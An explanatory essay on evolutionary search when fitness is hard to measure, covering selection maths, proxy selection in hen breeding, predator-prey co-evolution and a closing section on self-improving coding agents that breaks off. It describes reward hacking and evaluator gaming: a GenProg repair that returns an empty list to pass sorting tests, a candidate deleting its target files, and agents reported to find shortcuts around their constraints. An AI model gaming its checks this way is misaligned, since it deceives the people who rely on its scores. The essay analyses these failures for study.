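# Risks of evolutionary search over behaviour when fitness cannot be clearly measured

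## How evolutionary search works and what fitness does in it

Evolutionary search is a computer method for finding designs, modelled on breeding. A program keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of them, scores each one and makes the next round of copies from the higher scorers. Engineers use it when they can recognise a good answer but cannot derive one. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes a satellite antenna as perhaps its best-known product. Researchers have also evolved neural networks that steer robots and, more recently, computer programs and the written instructions that guide language models.

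The fitness function is the rule that assigns scores to candidates. The evaluator is whatever delivers the score, which may be a test suite, a simulator, a person or a trained model. A candidate's score determines whether it leaves descendants, so the quality of the search depends on how well the score reflects what the users want.

### The loop

Winfield describes the process for a four-legged robot whose leg segments vary in length. Each robot starts as a list of eight numbers, the lengths of the upper and lower segments of each leg. The computer tests every robot and picks parents according to the results (selection). It then mixes and mutates the parents' numbers (variation) and builds a new generation from the altered lists (inheritance), and the cycle repeats. Winfield calls this "robot husbandry" because a person has decided in advance what counts as fit, as a farmer does with cattle.

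The eight numbers are the robot's encoding, and the way it walks is its behaviour. Variation changes the encoding, and selection then keeps or discards robots based on their behaviour in the test. A leg length survives because robots that had it walked well in the test. If two robots with very different encodings perform identically in the test, selection cannot separate them, however differently they might behave elsewhere. In other systems, the encoding is the weights of a neural network, the text of a program, or a prompt.

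The choice of encoding matters a good deal. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) give the example of finding a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The obvious method is to start with a random graph and keep adding or removing edges. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system they used, instead evolves programs that generate graphs. Many elegant graphs have short programs, while the far more numerous mediocre ones may have none, so searching among programs favours simple structures. In the mode they used most, the encoding is even less direct. Each candidate is a program that searches for a good object for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds, regardless of how it searched.

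### One generation by hand

Suppose four walking robots cover 1, 2, 3 and 6 metres. Their mean is 3.0 metres and their total is 12. A common rule chooses parents in proportion to fitness, so the robots' chances in each draw are 1/12, 2/12, 3/12 and 6/12. The expected distance of a parent is then

(1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 6 × 6) / 12 = 50 / 12 ≈ 4.17 metres.

Selection has raised the mean from 3.0 among the candidates to 4.17 among the parents without improving any robot. The best one still covers 6 metres, and only variation can produce a robot that goes further. How much of the gain reaches the next generation depends on how closely the children's walking resembles their parents'.

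Under this rule, the gain equals the variance of the scores divided by their mean, here 3.5 / 3 ≈ 1.17. If all four robots covered 3 metres, the gain would be zero. Chance also affects the result, since the best robot has a 1 in 16 chance of not being chosen as a parent in any of the four draws.

Selection uses the recorded score, whatever produced it. Suppose the second robot has a gait that confuses the distance sensor, which credits it with 12 metres instead of 2. That robot now gets more than half of the parent places. The recorded mean rises from 5.5 among the candidates to about 8.6 among the parents, so the run looks very successful to someone watching only the scores, but the true mean rises only from 3.0 to about 3.2. If the confusing gait is heritable, it will be more common in the next generation.

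Proportional selection also depends on where the fitness scale starts. If 10 metres were added to every robot's distance, the gain would shrink from 1.17 metres to 0.27. Many designers therefore select by rank, for example by drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better one. Selection by rank needs no units, only a judge who can tell which of two candidates is better. The judge can be a person or a language model, so the loop can run on qualities that no one knows how to measure.

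### What the score has to do

A usable score must separate good candidates from bad ones and reward partial progress. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve excels when a problem has a smooth score that the search can gradually improve, and sometimes struggles otherwise. In one of their problems, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Counting the touching pairs would score a near miss no higher than a wide one. A continuous score based on the distances between the cylinders led to a faster and more successful search.

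Even a modest goal can need several measurements. In one experiment that Winfield reviews, three swimming robots with artificial tails, which modelled early fish, competed in a water tank to reach and circle a light. Only the stiffness and length of the tail evolved, over ten generations. The fitness function, "navigational prowess", rewarded a combination of reaching the light quickly, circling it closely, swimming fast and wobbling little.

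Leaving a quality out of the score can change the kind of design that evolves. Another experiment in Winfield's review evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on a simulated retina of eight pixels. Selection for performance alone produced tangled networks that were slow to adapt to new environments. When the researchers also selected against having many connections, the networks evolved separate modules and adapted faster.

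### The contrast with gradient descent

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent. They measure the network's error, use calculus to work out which small change to each weight would reduce it, make those changes, and repeat. This requires every step from the weights to the error to be differentiable, meaning that they can calculate how a tiny change in the step's input changes its output. The steps from a network's weights to a robot's fall down a staircase, or to a customer's decision to come back, are not all differentiable.

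Evolutionary search needs only a verdict on the whole behaviour. The variant called evolution strategies makes the contrast plain, because it adjusts the same weights that gradient descent would. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which compares the two approaches on language models, gives the update as

θ(new) = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The computer makes N copies of the model, adds random noise εᵢ to each copy's weights, and runs them. Zᵢ is the copy's reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, and α sets the step size. If the four walking robots were such copies, their Z values would be about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The new weights would move towards the noise that produced the 6-metre walk and away from the noise that produced the two shortest walks. The 3-metre robot would contribute nothing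 because its reward was average. The update can be calculated without knowing why the best robot walked far.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this method can fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of them. Researchers had long assumed that it could not work for models that large, because a single score gives little guidance on how to change so many weights. The method needs a great many trials, at least for harder tasks. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch this way requires large populations.

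*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) shows why someone would use evolutionary search despite its drawbacks. The aim was to make a model's answer to a question agree with its answer to a second question about its own knowledge. The model handles the two questions as independent inputs, so backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, cannot connect them. Evolution strategies can reward the two answers as a pair.

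Evolutionary search has a narrower advantage over reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also maximises a reward that need not be differentiable, but its usual forms for language models still compute gradients through the model itself. Flaws in the reward affect both methods.

### Three objectives for one robot

"Objective" can mean several things here, and *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives each its own name. For example, an evolutionary search might produce a household robot's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into movement.

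The **ideal objective** is what the designer wants. For the robot, that includes a clean home and many things the designer would never think to write down, such as leaving the cat unharmed. Ecoffet and colleagues include the wish for safety in the ideal objective even when no one states it.

The **explicit incentive** is the pressure that the search actually applies. If it is the weight of dirt collected in a ten-minute trial, a robot vacuum could score well by puncturing its own bag and collecting the same dirt repeatedly. Ecoffet and colleagues use this behaviour to illustrate reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive. The gap can also lead a robot to cause damage while doing its job. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, discusses a robot that reaches its destination as intended but knocks over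 an expensive vase on the way because the fitness function did not penalise breakage.

The **agent incentive** is what the evolved robot itself pursues. It arises when evolution produces a controller that keeps learning and adjusts its behaviour to get more of some internal signal. Selection keeps any signal that happened to lead to heavy loads of dirt during the trials, not specifically the weight of the dirt. The signal might be the rattle of grit in the suction tube, which accompanied dirt in the trials. Rice rattles too, so in a kitchen with an open bag of rice, the robot would head for the rice.

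A designer can therefore write the wrong score, or write a good score and still get a robot that pursues something else. In ordinary optimisation, the score is at least a fairly direct translation of what the designer wants. Open-ended search has no fixed target, so it lacks even this direct link.

### Where evolutionary search is in use

Older systems mutated candidates by altering their encodings at random, and most random changes to a program break it. The main recent change is that a language model now reads a promising candidate and proposes a sensible revision. *EvoX* (2026) distinguishes between asking the model to refine the candidate, for instance by tuning its parameters, and asking it to restructure the candidate, perhaps by switching to another family of algorithms.

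People can also influence the search through the prompt. When Georgiev and colleagues stated in the prompt that a construction of a certain size was possible, AlphaEvolve immediately found much better constructions than it had without the hint. The score still determined which programs were selected. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve's users supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring function that the system cannot modify. Experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report that a typical problem took a few hours to prepare, but most of their 67 problems came from the literature with a quantity to maximise or minimise already defined.

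Systems of this type are called evolutionary coding agents. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes their use in mathematics, chip-level code, compilers, cosmology and other fields. The researchers recorded 121 runs of 100 steps each and found that most of the effort went into dead ends. The line of descent from the starting program to the final best one was typically only six steps long in mathematics and four in competitive programming. About 30% of the lines of code the search added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The researchers also warn that a rising best score is ambiguous, because the search may have found a new algorithm, retuned an old one, recombined ideas the model already had, or overfitted to the evaluator.

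Prompts evolve in much the same way. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that treat prompts as "genes" and have a language model merge two parents or reword one. Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions for mutating prompts. DEEVO is meant for cases where no numerical score exists. It has language models debate and uses the win rate as fitness, though the win rate measures only success in debate.

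Some researchers evolve parts of agents, which are language models with tools and memory for carrying out tasks. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) keeps the underlying coding agent fixed and evolves a population of written guidance and skills around it. Each round takes 40 to 60 minutes. According to the paper, people still designed the surrounding loop in most earlier systems.

In June 2026, the Tokyo company Sakana AI set up the Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which builds on such methods to develop self-improving AI. The company's earlier work includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, and ShinkaEvolve, which evolved a new formula for balancing the load inside large language models. Sakana AI reports that, in two years of this work, some self-modifications passed benchmarks and then failed in deployment, and some agents found shortcuts around their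 constraints. It treats such failures as the central engineering problem.

Recursive, a start-up with similar ambitions, raised $650 million to build AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms", according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that the company released Flint, a free coding model for laptops that its own AI helped to build, in October 2026. Open-ended algorithms need not be evolutionary, so Recursive is a less certain example than Sakana AI. Jeff Clune, one of its founders, co-wrote the paper that defined the three objectives above. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that such algorithms carry unique risks because they are creative and can surprise their makers, but he expects the benefits to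 be greater.

The distance a robot walks and the number of edges in a graph are easy to measure, but many of the qualities people want from a household robot or an automated researcher are not. Lehman observed in 2019 that the field had no procedure for writing a correct and complete fitness function for a system that has to behave appropriately among people. The evolutionary loop will still run on any evaluation it is given, even one that doesn't capture what people want.

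## What it means that fitness cannot be clearly measured

Fitness can be impossible to measure for several reasons. Five are worth separating because a remedy for one may not help with another, although a single system often faces more than one.

### Five obstacles

People may recognise a quality without being able to specify it. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of search guided by human taste, gives the example of lighting a computer-generated scene. Most people can tell good lighting from bad but lack the skill to produce the mood they want. In one experiment, the aim was to light a woman's figure as a villainous actress making her debut. Anyone can judge whether the picture works, but no one has a formula for calculating how villainous she looks from the positions and brightness of the three lights.

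Other qualities show up only late or rarely. Suppose a household robot has a fault that makes it injure the cat on one day in a thousand. A ten-day trial would reveal the fault only about 1% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰). In the other 99% of trials, the faulty robot would beat a sound one if it cleaned slightly faster. The designer knows what to look for, but selection usually happens before the fault appears.

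Fitness may also depend on which other agents are present. How well a robot evades pursuit, for example, depends on the pursuer. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) points out that when predators and prey evolve together, a steady score may mean that neither side is improving or that both are. The predators' score may rise because they have improved or because the prey have become worse.

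Sometimes the quality combines several aims that no one has weighed against each other. Lehman discusses programs that evolve to predict which borrowers will repay. A lender wants efficient lending that also respects legal and moral norms, and some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose program A earns a return of 4% and wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, while program B earns 3% and wrongly refuses 2%. If one percentage point of return is worth five points of wrongful refusals, B is better. If it is worth ten, A is better. Both quantities can be measured, but the lending data do not show how much weight each should get.

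Designers can postpone choosing a trade-off between aims by keeping the aims separate during the search, though someone still has to pick from the results. According to *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, keeping them separate lets the search explore several trade-offs and produces more varied behaviour.

The hardest case is a goal for which no one yet knows what would count as success, such as having an automated researcher open a fruitful new field. Experts can check its papers against the standards of existing fields, but a new field may need standards that nobody has thought of. Showing them more candidates, which helps with lighting, would not help here because they might not recognise a good one. Robot designers face a version of this problem when they hope to evolve robots for situations that no one anticipated. *Fitness functions in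 evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2009) notes that even the overall abilities of animals and humans are hard to describe.

### Difficulties that look similar

A score can measure the right thing even if it is noisy, slow to obtain or a poor guide to search. Repeating tests can reduce noise. For example, researchers who evolved a robot dog to push a ball averaged the distance the ball moved over several trials. In another experiment that Nelson and colleagues review, a robot over a metre tall needed about 200 hours to test 50 generations of 75 controllers, or roughly three minutes per test. More money or faster simulators can shorten such testing.

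A score that takes a lot of testing to measure differs only in degree from one that depends on a rare event. About 3,000 days of trials would have a 95% chance of revealing the cat-injuring fault. Testing each of 100 candidates for that long in each of 100 generations would take 30 million robot-days, so in practice the designer has to select on something else.

A score can also be accurate at the goal but misleading on the way there. Suppose a robot has to reach a lamp in a building, and its score is its straight-line distance from the lamp. A distance of zero means success, but a robot stuck behind a wall beside the lamp scores better than one halfway along the only open route. The designer can measure success here but needs a better way to search for it.

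### What designers select on instead

The loop needs some verdict, so designers who cannot measure the quality itself choose a substitute.

| Substitute | Obstacle it answers | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made score | Results come late or rarely (it measures an early sign); aims have no ranking (it fixes the weights) | The score rises without the quality, or the formula confines the search to the designer's own solution |
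| Human choice | People recognise the quality but cannot write it down | Tired or inconsistent verdicts, and a preference for what looks good at a glance |
| Trained judge | The same, when there are too many candidates for people to assess | Candidates that exploit the judge's mistakes |
| Contests between candidates | Fitness depends on who else is present | Strategies that go round in circles, or work only against current rivals |
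| Novelty | No one knows what would count as success | Variety that is of no use |
| Bare survival | No one knows what would count as success, or it depends on the whole environment | Any trait that helps candidates persist or spread, wanted or not |

Designers often combine these. In *Embodied artificial evolution*, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) envisage populations of physical objects in which the environment does the selecting, either alone or together with a score for a task the user sets. In a robot tournament that Nelson and colleagues describe, each controller earned 1.5 points for a win and lost half a point for a draw and a full point for a defeat. If no controller in the population could win a game, the program instead used a hand-made score that rewarded distance travelled.

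### How much knowledge a working score contains

Nelson and colleagues classify the fitness functions of evolutionary robotics by how much the designer must already know about the solution. Functions based on training data, which give the correct response to each situation, require the most knowledge, and aggregate functions require the least because they measure only what the robot achieved, not how it did so. Most of the functions in their survey lay between these extremes, and designers had arrived at them by trial and error.

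In one experiment, a small wheeled robot had to travel around a maze without touching the walls. At each moment it earned

f = mean(v₁, v₂) × (1 − √|v₁ − v₂|) × (1 − s)

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of its two wheels and s is the strongest reading from its proximity sensors. Nothing in the formula measures progress around the maze. The designers instead described how they expected a good robot to drive: fast, straight and clear of the walls.

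If all the quantities run from 0 to 1, a robot with both wheels at 0.8 and a sensor reading of 0.1 earns 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.72. A robot that spins, with wheel speeds of 0.9 and 0.1 and the same sensor reading, earns only about 0.05. Without the middle factor, spinning would earn 0.45. After 50 generations of selection on this score, the best controller could drive around indefinitely without hitting a wall or getting stuck in a corner.

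Designers put so much knowledge into a score because evolution may not get started without it. Suppose a robot has to find scattered objects and carry them to a nest, and its fitness is the number of objects in the nest at the end. The first controllers are random and cannot navigate or recognise an object. They almost certainly all score zero, so selection has no basis for favouring any of them. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem.

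Two teams got around this problem in different ways when they evolved robots to pick up pegs and drop them outside an arena. One team used an elaborate scoring procedure that, in the judgement of Nelson and colleagues, allowed only one overall solution: wander until a peg appears, pick it up, go to the edge and drop it. The best robots succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. The other team, working only in simulation, scored only how quickly the robot finished. It first started the robot with the peg already in its gripper, then with the peg directly in front of it, and finally from random positions. This team put its knowledge of the solution into the training environments instead of the score.

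Building more knowledge of the task into a fitness score does not always improve it. Researchers compared four scores for pushing a box towards a light, and the simplest reportedly gave the best results, although the comparison was too small to settle the matter. One team scored a six-legged robot by multiplying four terms for leg strokes, motor overload, balance and belly scraping. Another team measured only how far its six-legged robot walked on a treadmill and had working gaits after 23 generations.

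These successes involved tasks with an obvious physical result. The most complex behaviours in the survey combined only three or four simpler ones. Nelson and colleagues concluded that the question of how to select for truly complex behaviour remained largely unanswered.

### When a person does the choosing

In interactive evolutionary computation, a person replaces the fitness function. The program shows a set of candidates, the person rates them or picks favourites, and the program breeds the next set. Takagi describes an art program, SBART, in which each candidate is a formula that gives every pixel its colour. The user chooses from 20 pictures, receives 20 offspring and repeats this until satisfied, without ever having to explain what makes a picture good.

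The lighting experiment compared this method with adjusting the three lights by hand. The method helped designers with little or no experience but made no significant difference for experienced ones, who already had explicit intentions. We would expect this if the method mainly helps people who can recognise a result but cannot produce it.

The main weakness of using a person to judge fitness is fatigue. Takagi puts the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations. With 20 pictures per generation, a person makes at most 400 judgments. The robot experiments surveyed by Nelson and colleagues commonly used 20 to 100 candidates and 20 to 300 generations, or up to 30,000 evaluations. One used 10,000 candidates for 250 generations, or 2.5 million evaluations. Sounds and films are harder to judge than pictures because the person has to take them one at a time and remember the earlier ones.

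*Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics* (Wang and Takagi, 2005) called fatigue the biggest technological hurdle for interactive evolutionary computation. *Research progress survey on interactive evolutionary computation* (Pei and Takagi, 2024) reports that most papers in the field present applications and that almost all the others try to reduce fatigue.

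People are also inconsistent, because their idea of what they want shifts, and so does their judgement of how close a candidate comes to it. This may matter less than one would expect. Takagi cites simulations, based on measured fluctuations in people's ratings, in which these fluctuations had little effect on the search. The search also doesn't have to be precise, since any design that the user cannot distinguish from the ideal is good enough.

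A lasting change in the user's standards would cause a different problem. Take, Onishi and colleagues, in *Analysis of Changes Occurring to Interactive Evolutionary Computation Users*, suggest that people may become more aware of their preferences as they repeat their evaluations. If so, their later verdicts may be better than their earlier ones. But the search may already have discarded candidates they would now prefer, and averaging the early and late verdicts would not bring those candidates back.

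Predicting the user's verdicts can spare them some of the work. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues, 2006) did this for the design of a vibrating part in a micromachine, comparing four machine-learning classifiers with a system of four simple rules. When a predictor supplies the scores, selection acts on a model of the user's taste, and candidates can be selected because of the model's mistakes. Lehman also mentions sharing the breeding among many people, though they may select for different things.

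Neither approach reveals behaviour that the evaluator isn't shown. Someone who watches each household robot for a minute can judge whether it moves gently, but is very unlikely to see it injure the cat.

### When candidates compete with one another

Contests remove the need for an outside standard, because candidates are judged against each other. But a long series of wins may not produce progress, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose everyone in a population plays rock. A mutant that plays paper beats them all, and its descendants take over. Scissors then replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors, which returns the population to where it started.

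| Generation | Plays | Score against the previous generation | Average score against rock, paper and scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | 0.5 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who watches only the contests sees three perfect victories in a row, but generation 4 is identical to generation 1 and would lose to generation 2. This game had no better strategy to find, but in a richer game one may appear and then disappear again.

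*Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) reports such cycling in simulated robots. The predator had a camera, while the prey could move twice as fast but could sense the predator only within a few centimetres. Each side had 100 candidates and evolved for 100 generations. If the predator touched the prey in time, it scored 1 and the prey scored 0. Otherwise, the scores were reversed. Every candidate faced the best opponents of the previous ten generations.

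To check for lasting progress, Nolfi and Floreano tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents from the entire run. On average over ten runs, later robots did no better than earlier ones.

The robots' strategies explain this result. Predators that chased could catch prey that sat still near a wall, but prey that kept moving fast escaped them. Predators that waited for prey to come close did well against these fast movers. Prey could then safely sit still again, which restored the advantage of chasing. In the best run, fast-moving prey appeared at generation 21, vanished 15 generations later and returned at generations 58 and 98.

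One remedy is a "hall of fame", which keeps the best candidates of every generation as test opponents. When Nolfi and Floreano drew opponents at random from all earlier generations, scores against the best opponents from the whole run rose close to the maximum. But in direct matches against robots from the ordinary runs, these robots had a smaller advantage than expected from those scores.

Cycling also depends on what the robots can sense. When the prey had a camera too, both sides improved even without the hall of fame, and these robots tended to beat those that had evolved with the hall of fame. Nolfi and Floreano had expected that prey with better senses could refine their way of escaping instead of switching to a completely different one.

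Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress: local progress against current opponents, historical progress against past ones, and global progress against all possible opponents. Testing candidates against a hall of fame of past opponents ensures historical progress, but the candidates can become too specialised in beating its members. Cycling was the most common outcome in the earlier experiments that Simione and Nolfi reviewed.

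One algorithm for evolving predator and prey robots uses populations of 80. A few candidates evolve against ten opponents, and the algorithm then ranks them by how they perform against all 80. It drops those that have improved against the ten but become worse against the rest. The robots made global progress over many generations, so cycling through the same strategies is avoidable, at least in this task. The other 70 opponents come from the same evolving population as the ten, so they may not resemble what a robot would meet elsewhere.

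## Selecting on a stand-in for what is wanted

Designers select on a stand-in for the quality they want, such as the weight of collected dirt for the cleanliness of a home. Selecting on dirt helps only if candidates that collect more of it also tend to leave cleaner homes. A short equation from population genetics describes how much it helps, for computer programs as well as for animals.

### The Price equation

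George Price published the equation in 1970. It divides the change in a population's average, from one generation to the next, into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a candidate's value for some trait, and w is the number of offspring it leaves. When designers choose parents in proportion to their scores, the score can serve as w. A bar or an E marks an average over the population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if candidates with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, so the first term is the effect of selection. The second term covers differences between parents and their children, such as those caused by mutation, and Δz is that difference for each parent. The equation follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any population and any way of choosing parents.

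For the four robots that walked 1, 2, 3 and 6 metres, both w and z are the distance walked. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so the first term is the gain of 3.5 / 3 ≈ 1.17 metres found earlier. If mutation shortens every child's walk by half a metre, the second term is −0.5 and the mean rises from 3.0 to only 3.67.

The faulty sensor changed w but not z. It cut the covariance to 1.0 and raised the mean score to 5.5, so the true gain was only 1.0 / 5.5 ≈ 0.18 metres.

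The trait z can also be something the designer never scores. Suppose the four robots knock over 0, 1, 1 and 4 vases on their walks, an average of 1.5. The covariance between distance and vases is 2.75, so selection for distance raises the average by 2.75 / 3 ≈ 0.92, to about 2.4 vases per robot. The average rises even though the fitness function has no term for vases, because the robot that walked furthest also knocked over the most.

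The equation describes one generation and does not predict the covariance in the next. Selection changes the population, so a measure that tracked the wanted quality among early candidates may not track it among later ones.

### How an unmeasured trait moves

Animal breeders forecast such side effects with a second formula. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) gives the classical version for a trait under direct selection. The response per generation is the selection intensity times the accuracy times the genetic standard deviation. Intensity is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, in standard deviations. Keeping the best 20% gives an intensity of 1.4. Accuracy is the correlation between what the breeder selects on and the genetic value the breeder wants to improve.

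If breeders select on trait X, the response in an unmeasured trait Y is

response in Y = i × h(X) × h(Y) × r × σ(Y)

where i is the intensity and σ(Y) is the standard deviation of Y. Each h is the square root of a heritability, which is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. The genetic correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, shows how far the same inherited differences affect both traits. For evolved robots, the uninherited part of the variation is mostly luck in the test. A negative r might arise because one number in the encoding makes a robot both faster and rougher.

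If the selection intensity is 1.4, the square roots of the heritabilities are 0.6 for the measured trait and 0.5 for the unmeasured one, and their genetic correlation is −0.4, then the measured trait improves by 1.4 × 0.6² ≈ 0.50 standard deviations per generation and the unmeasured trait changes by 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (−0.4) ≈ −0.17. If these values held for ten generations, the average candidate would be worse on the unmeasured trait than about 95% of the original population.

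They would probably not hold for that long, because selection itself changes the genetic variances and correlations (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014, *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*). The formula also assumes gradual change, so it is of little use for predicting a single mutation that suddenly fools the evaluator.

The sign of r determines whether selecting on the stand-in improves or worsens the wanted quality. With a correlation of +0.4, the unmeasured trait would improve by 0.17 standard deviations per generation without any extra selection. Breeders estimate r by measuring both traits in related animals. A designer who cannot measure the wanted quality cannot estimate r and has to guess whether it is positive.

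### Hens bred for eggs

Egg farming is a clear example. Breeders want productive flocks, and the obvious measure is the number of eggs each hen lays. But hens that share a cage may peck each other, sometimes to death, so a hen's genes affect her cagemates' output as well as her own.

Ellen and colleagues add up these effects. In a cage of n birds, a hen's total genetic contribution is the effect of her genes on herself plus (n − 1) times their effect on each cagemate. If an aggressive hen's genes lead her to lay 10 extra eggs a year but each of her 11 cagemates to lay 2 fewer, her total contribution is 10 − 22 = −12 eggs. A breeder who counts only the hen's own eggs would choose her as a parent, and the flock would become less productive. Experiments have produced this kind of reversal. When one researcher selected individual flour beetles for larger population size, the population shrank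 in the next generation.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, scored the group instead. He housed each family of White Leghorns together in a cage and kept or rejected the family as a whole. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Unselected hens living alone had a similar rate, 9.1%, so sharing a cage no longer noticeably raised the risk of death. Annual eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, largely because more hens survived to lay them.

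The 1996 experiment had no line bred on individual output, but a later comparison that Muir and colleagues describe included one. Breeders had continued to select a commercial line from the same stock for its productivity in single-bird cages. About 20 years after the first sample, the researchers tested these hens against the group-selected line and an unselected control.

| Line | Eggs when housed alone | Deaths in 12-bird cages by 58 weeks of age |
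|---|---|---|
| Selected on individual output | Most | 89% |
| Selected by group | Second | 20% |
| Unselected | Fewest | 54% |

The commercial breeders counted eggs accurately, but in cages where a hen had no one to peck. The comparison is weakened because the lines differed in more than the method of selection, and because the researchers left beaks untrimmed and lights bright so that pecking would show fully, whereas commercial farms trim beaks and dim the lights. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* cites a roughly tenfold rise in deaths from aggression over 20 years of commercial selection, a much larger change than the one from 54% to 89%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

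### Why more search can make things worse

When the score is imperfect, whether a bigger search gives better results depends on what the extra candidates include.

Suppose that for ordinary candidates the score equals the true value, and that these values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying an exploit that adds 10 to its score and subtracts 5 from its true value. The designer draws N candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of them carries the exploit is 1 − 0.9999ᴺ.

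| Candidates tried | Chance of meeting the exploit | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.9 | −1.6 |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% | 11.5 | −3.5 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates raises the winner's score. The winner's true value hardly changes between 100 and 1,000 candidates, and in larger searches it falls below that of a candidate picked at random. A designer who validated the method on 100 candidates would probably see no problem. A person breeding pictures, who makes at most 400 judgments, would have about a 4% chance of encountering the exploit. The robot experiment, with 2.5 million evaluations, would almost certainly encounter it.

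This result holds only if the exploit scores higher than the best honest work. If it added only 2 points, the best of the ten or so carriers among 100,000 candidates would score about 3.5, and an honest candidate scoring about 4.4 would usually win. Exploits are therefore most dangerous where honest progress is slow or has a ceiling.

Real evolutionary search doesn't draw candidates independently, which can make it more or less likely than random sampling to find an exploit. If a half-working exploit earns a slightly higher score, its carriers leave more descendants, some of which may complete it. The search can then find an exploit far too rare for random sampling to find. If the exploit raises the score only when complete, selection doesn't help the search find it.

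### Misspecified fitness in practice

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts of evolution experiments that surprised the people who ran them. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how such failures happen but not how often. They judge that the most common surprise in the field is probably selecting for something other than what was intended.

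In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk, and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies instead of limbs. They fell over, which turned the energy of their starting height into speed, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each body settle before the measurement began.

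GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. The winning repair made the program return an empty list, which the tests counted as ordered. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the test was written, it and every other candidate then received perfect scores.

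William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists had checked their energy model carefully, but the search put all the atoms at the same point in space, an arrangement the model had never been used on. They patched the model and tried again. The new results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

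Lehman and colleagues conclude that fitness functions often omit what experts take for granted. No physicist would propose stacking the atoms, so none had thought to penalise it. GenProg's candidate program could also access the files that determined its score. Stricter separation between candidates and evaluator would have prevented this.

A trained model used to measure fitness can fail in a similar way. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes images evolved to score highly on neural networks that sort photographs into categories. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the algorithm sent each image to the network to get its fitness, and kept a varied population so that it could find high-scoring images for many categories at once. The resulting images were unrecognisable to people, but the network assigned them to familiar categories with near-certainty.

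The survey attributes the network's confidence to these images lying far from the boundaries between its categories. A network that learns to tell lions from tigers and teapots learns those boundaries, and an image can be far on the lion side of all of them without looking like a lion. The network's confidence is a reasonable measure for photographs like those it learned from, but selection pushes images away from that kind of photograph until confidence is no longer a reasonable measure.

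The problem is not specific to evolution. Evolution produced two kinds of fooling image, one for each way of encoding the images, and gradient ascent, which uses calculus to raise the network's confidence, produced a third.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most systems that use language models to evolve software track their progress through programs and a single score for each. The SEAEVO system adds a written description of each program's strategy, which helps the search avoid exhausted ideas, but it leaves the evaluation unchanged.

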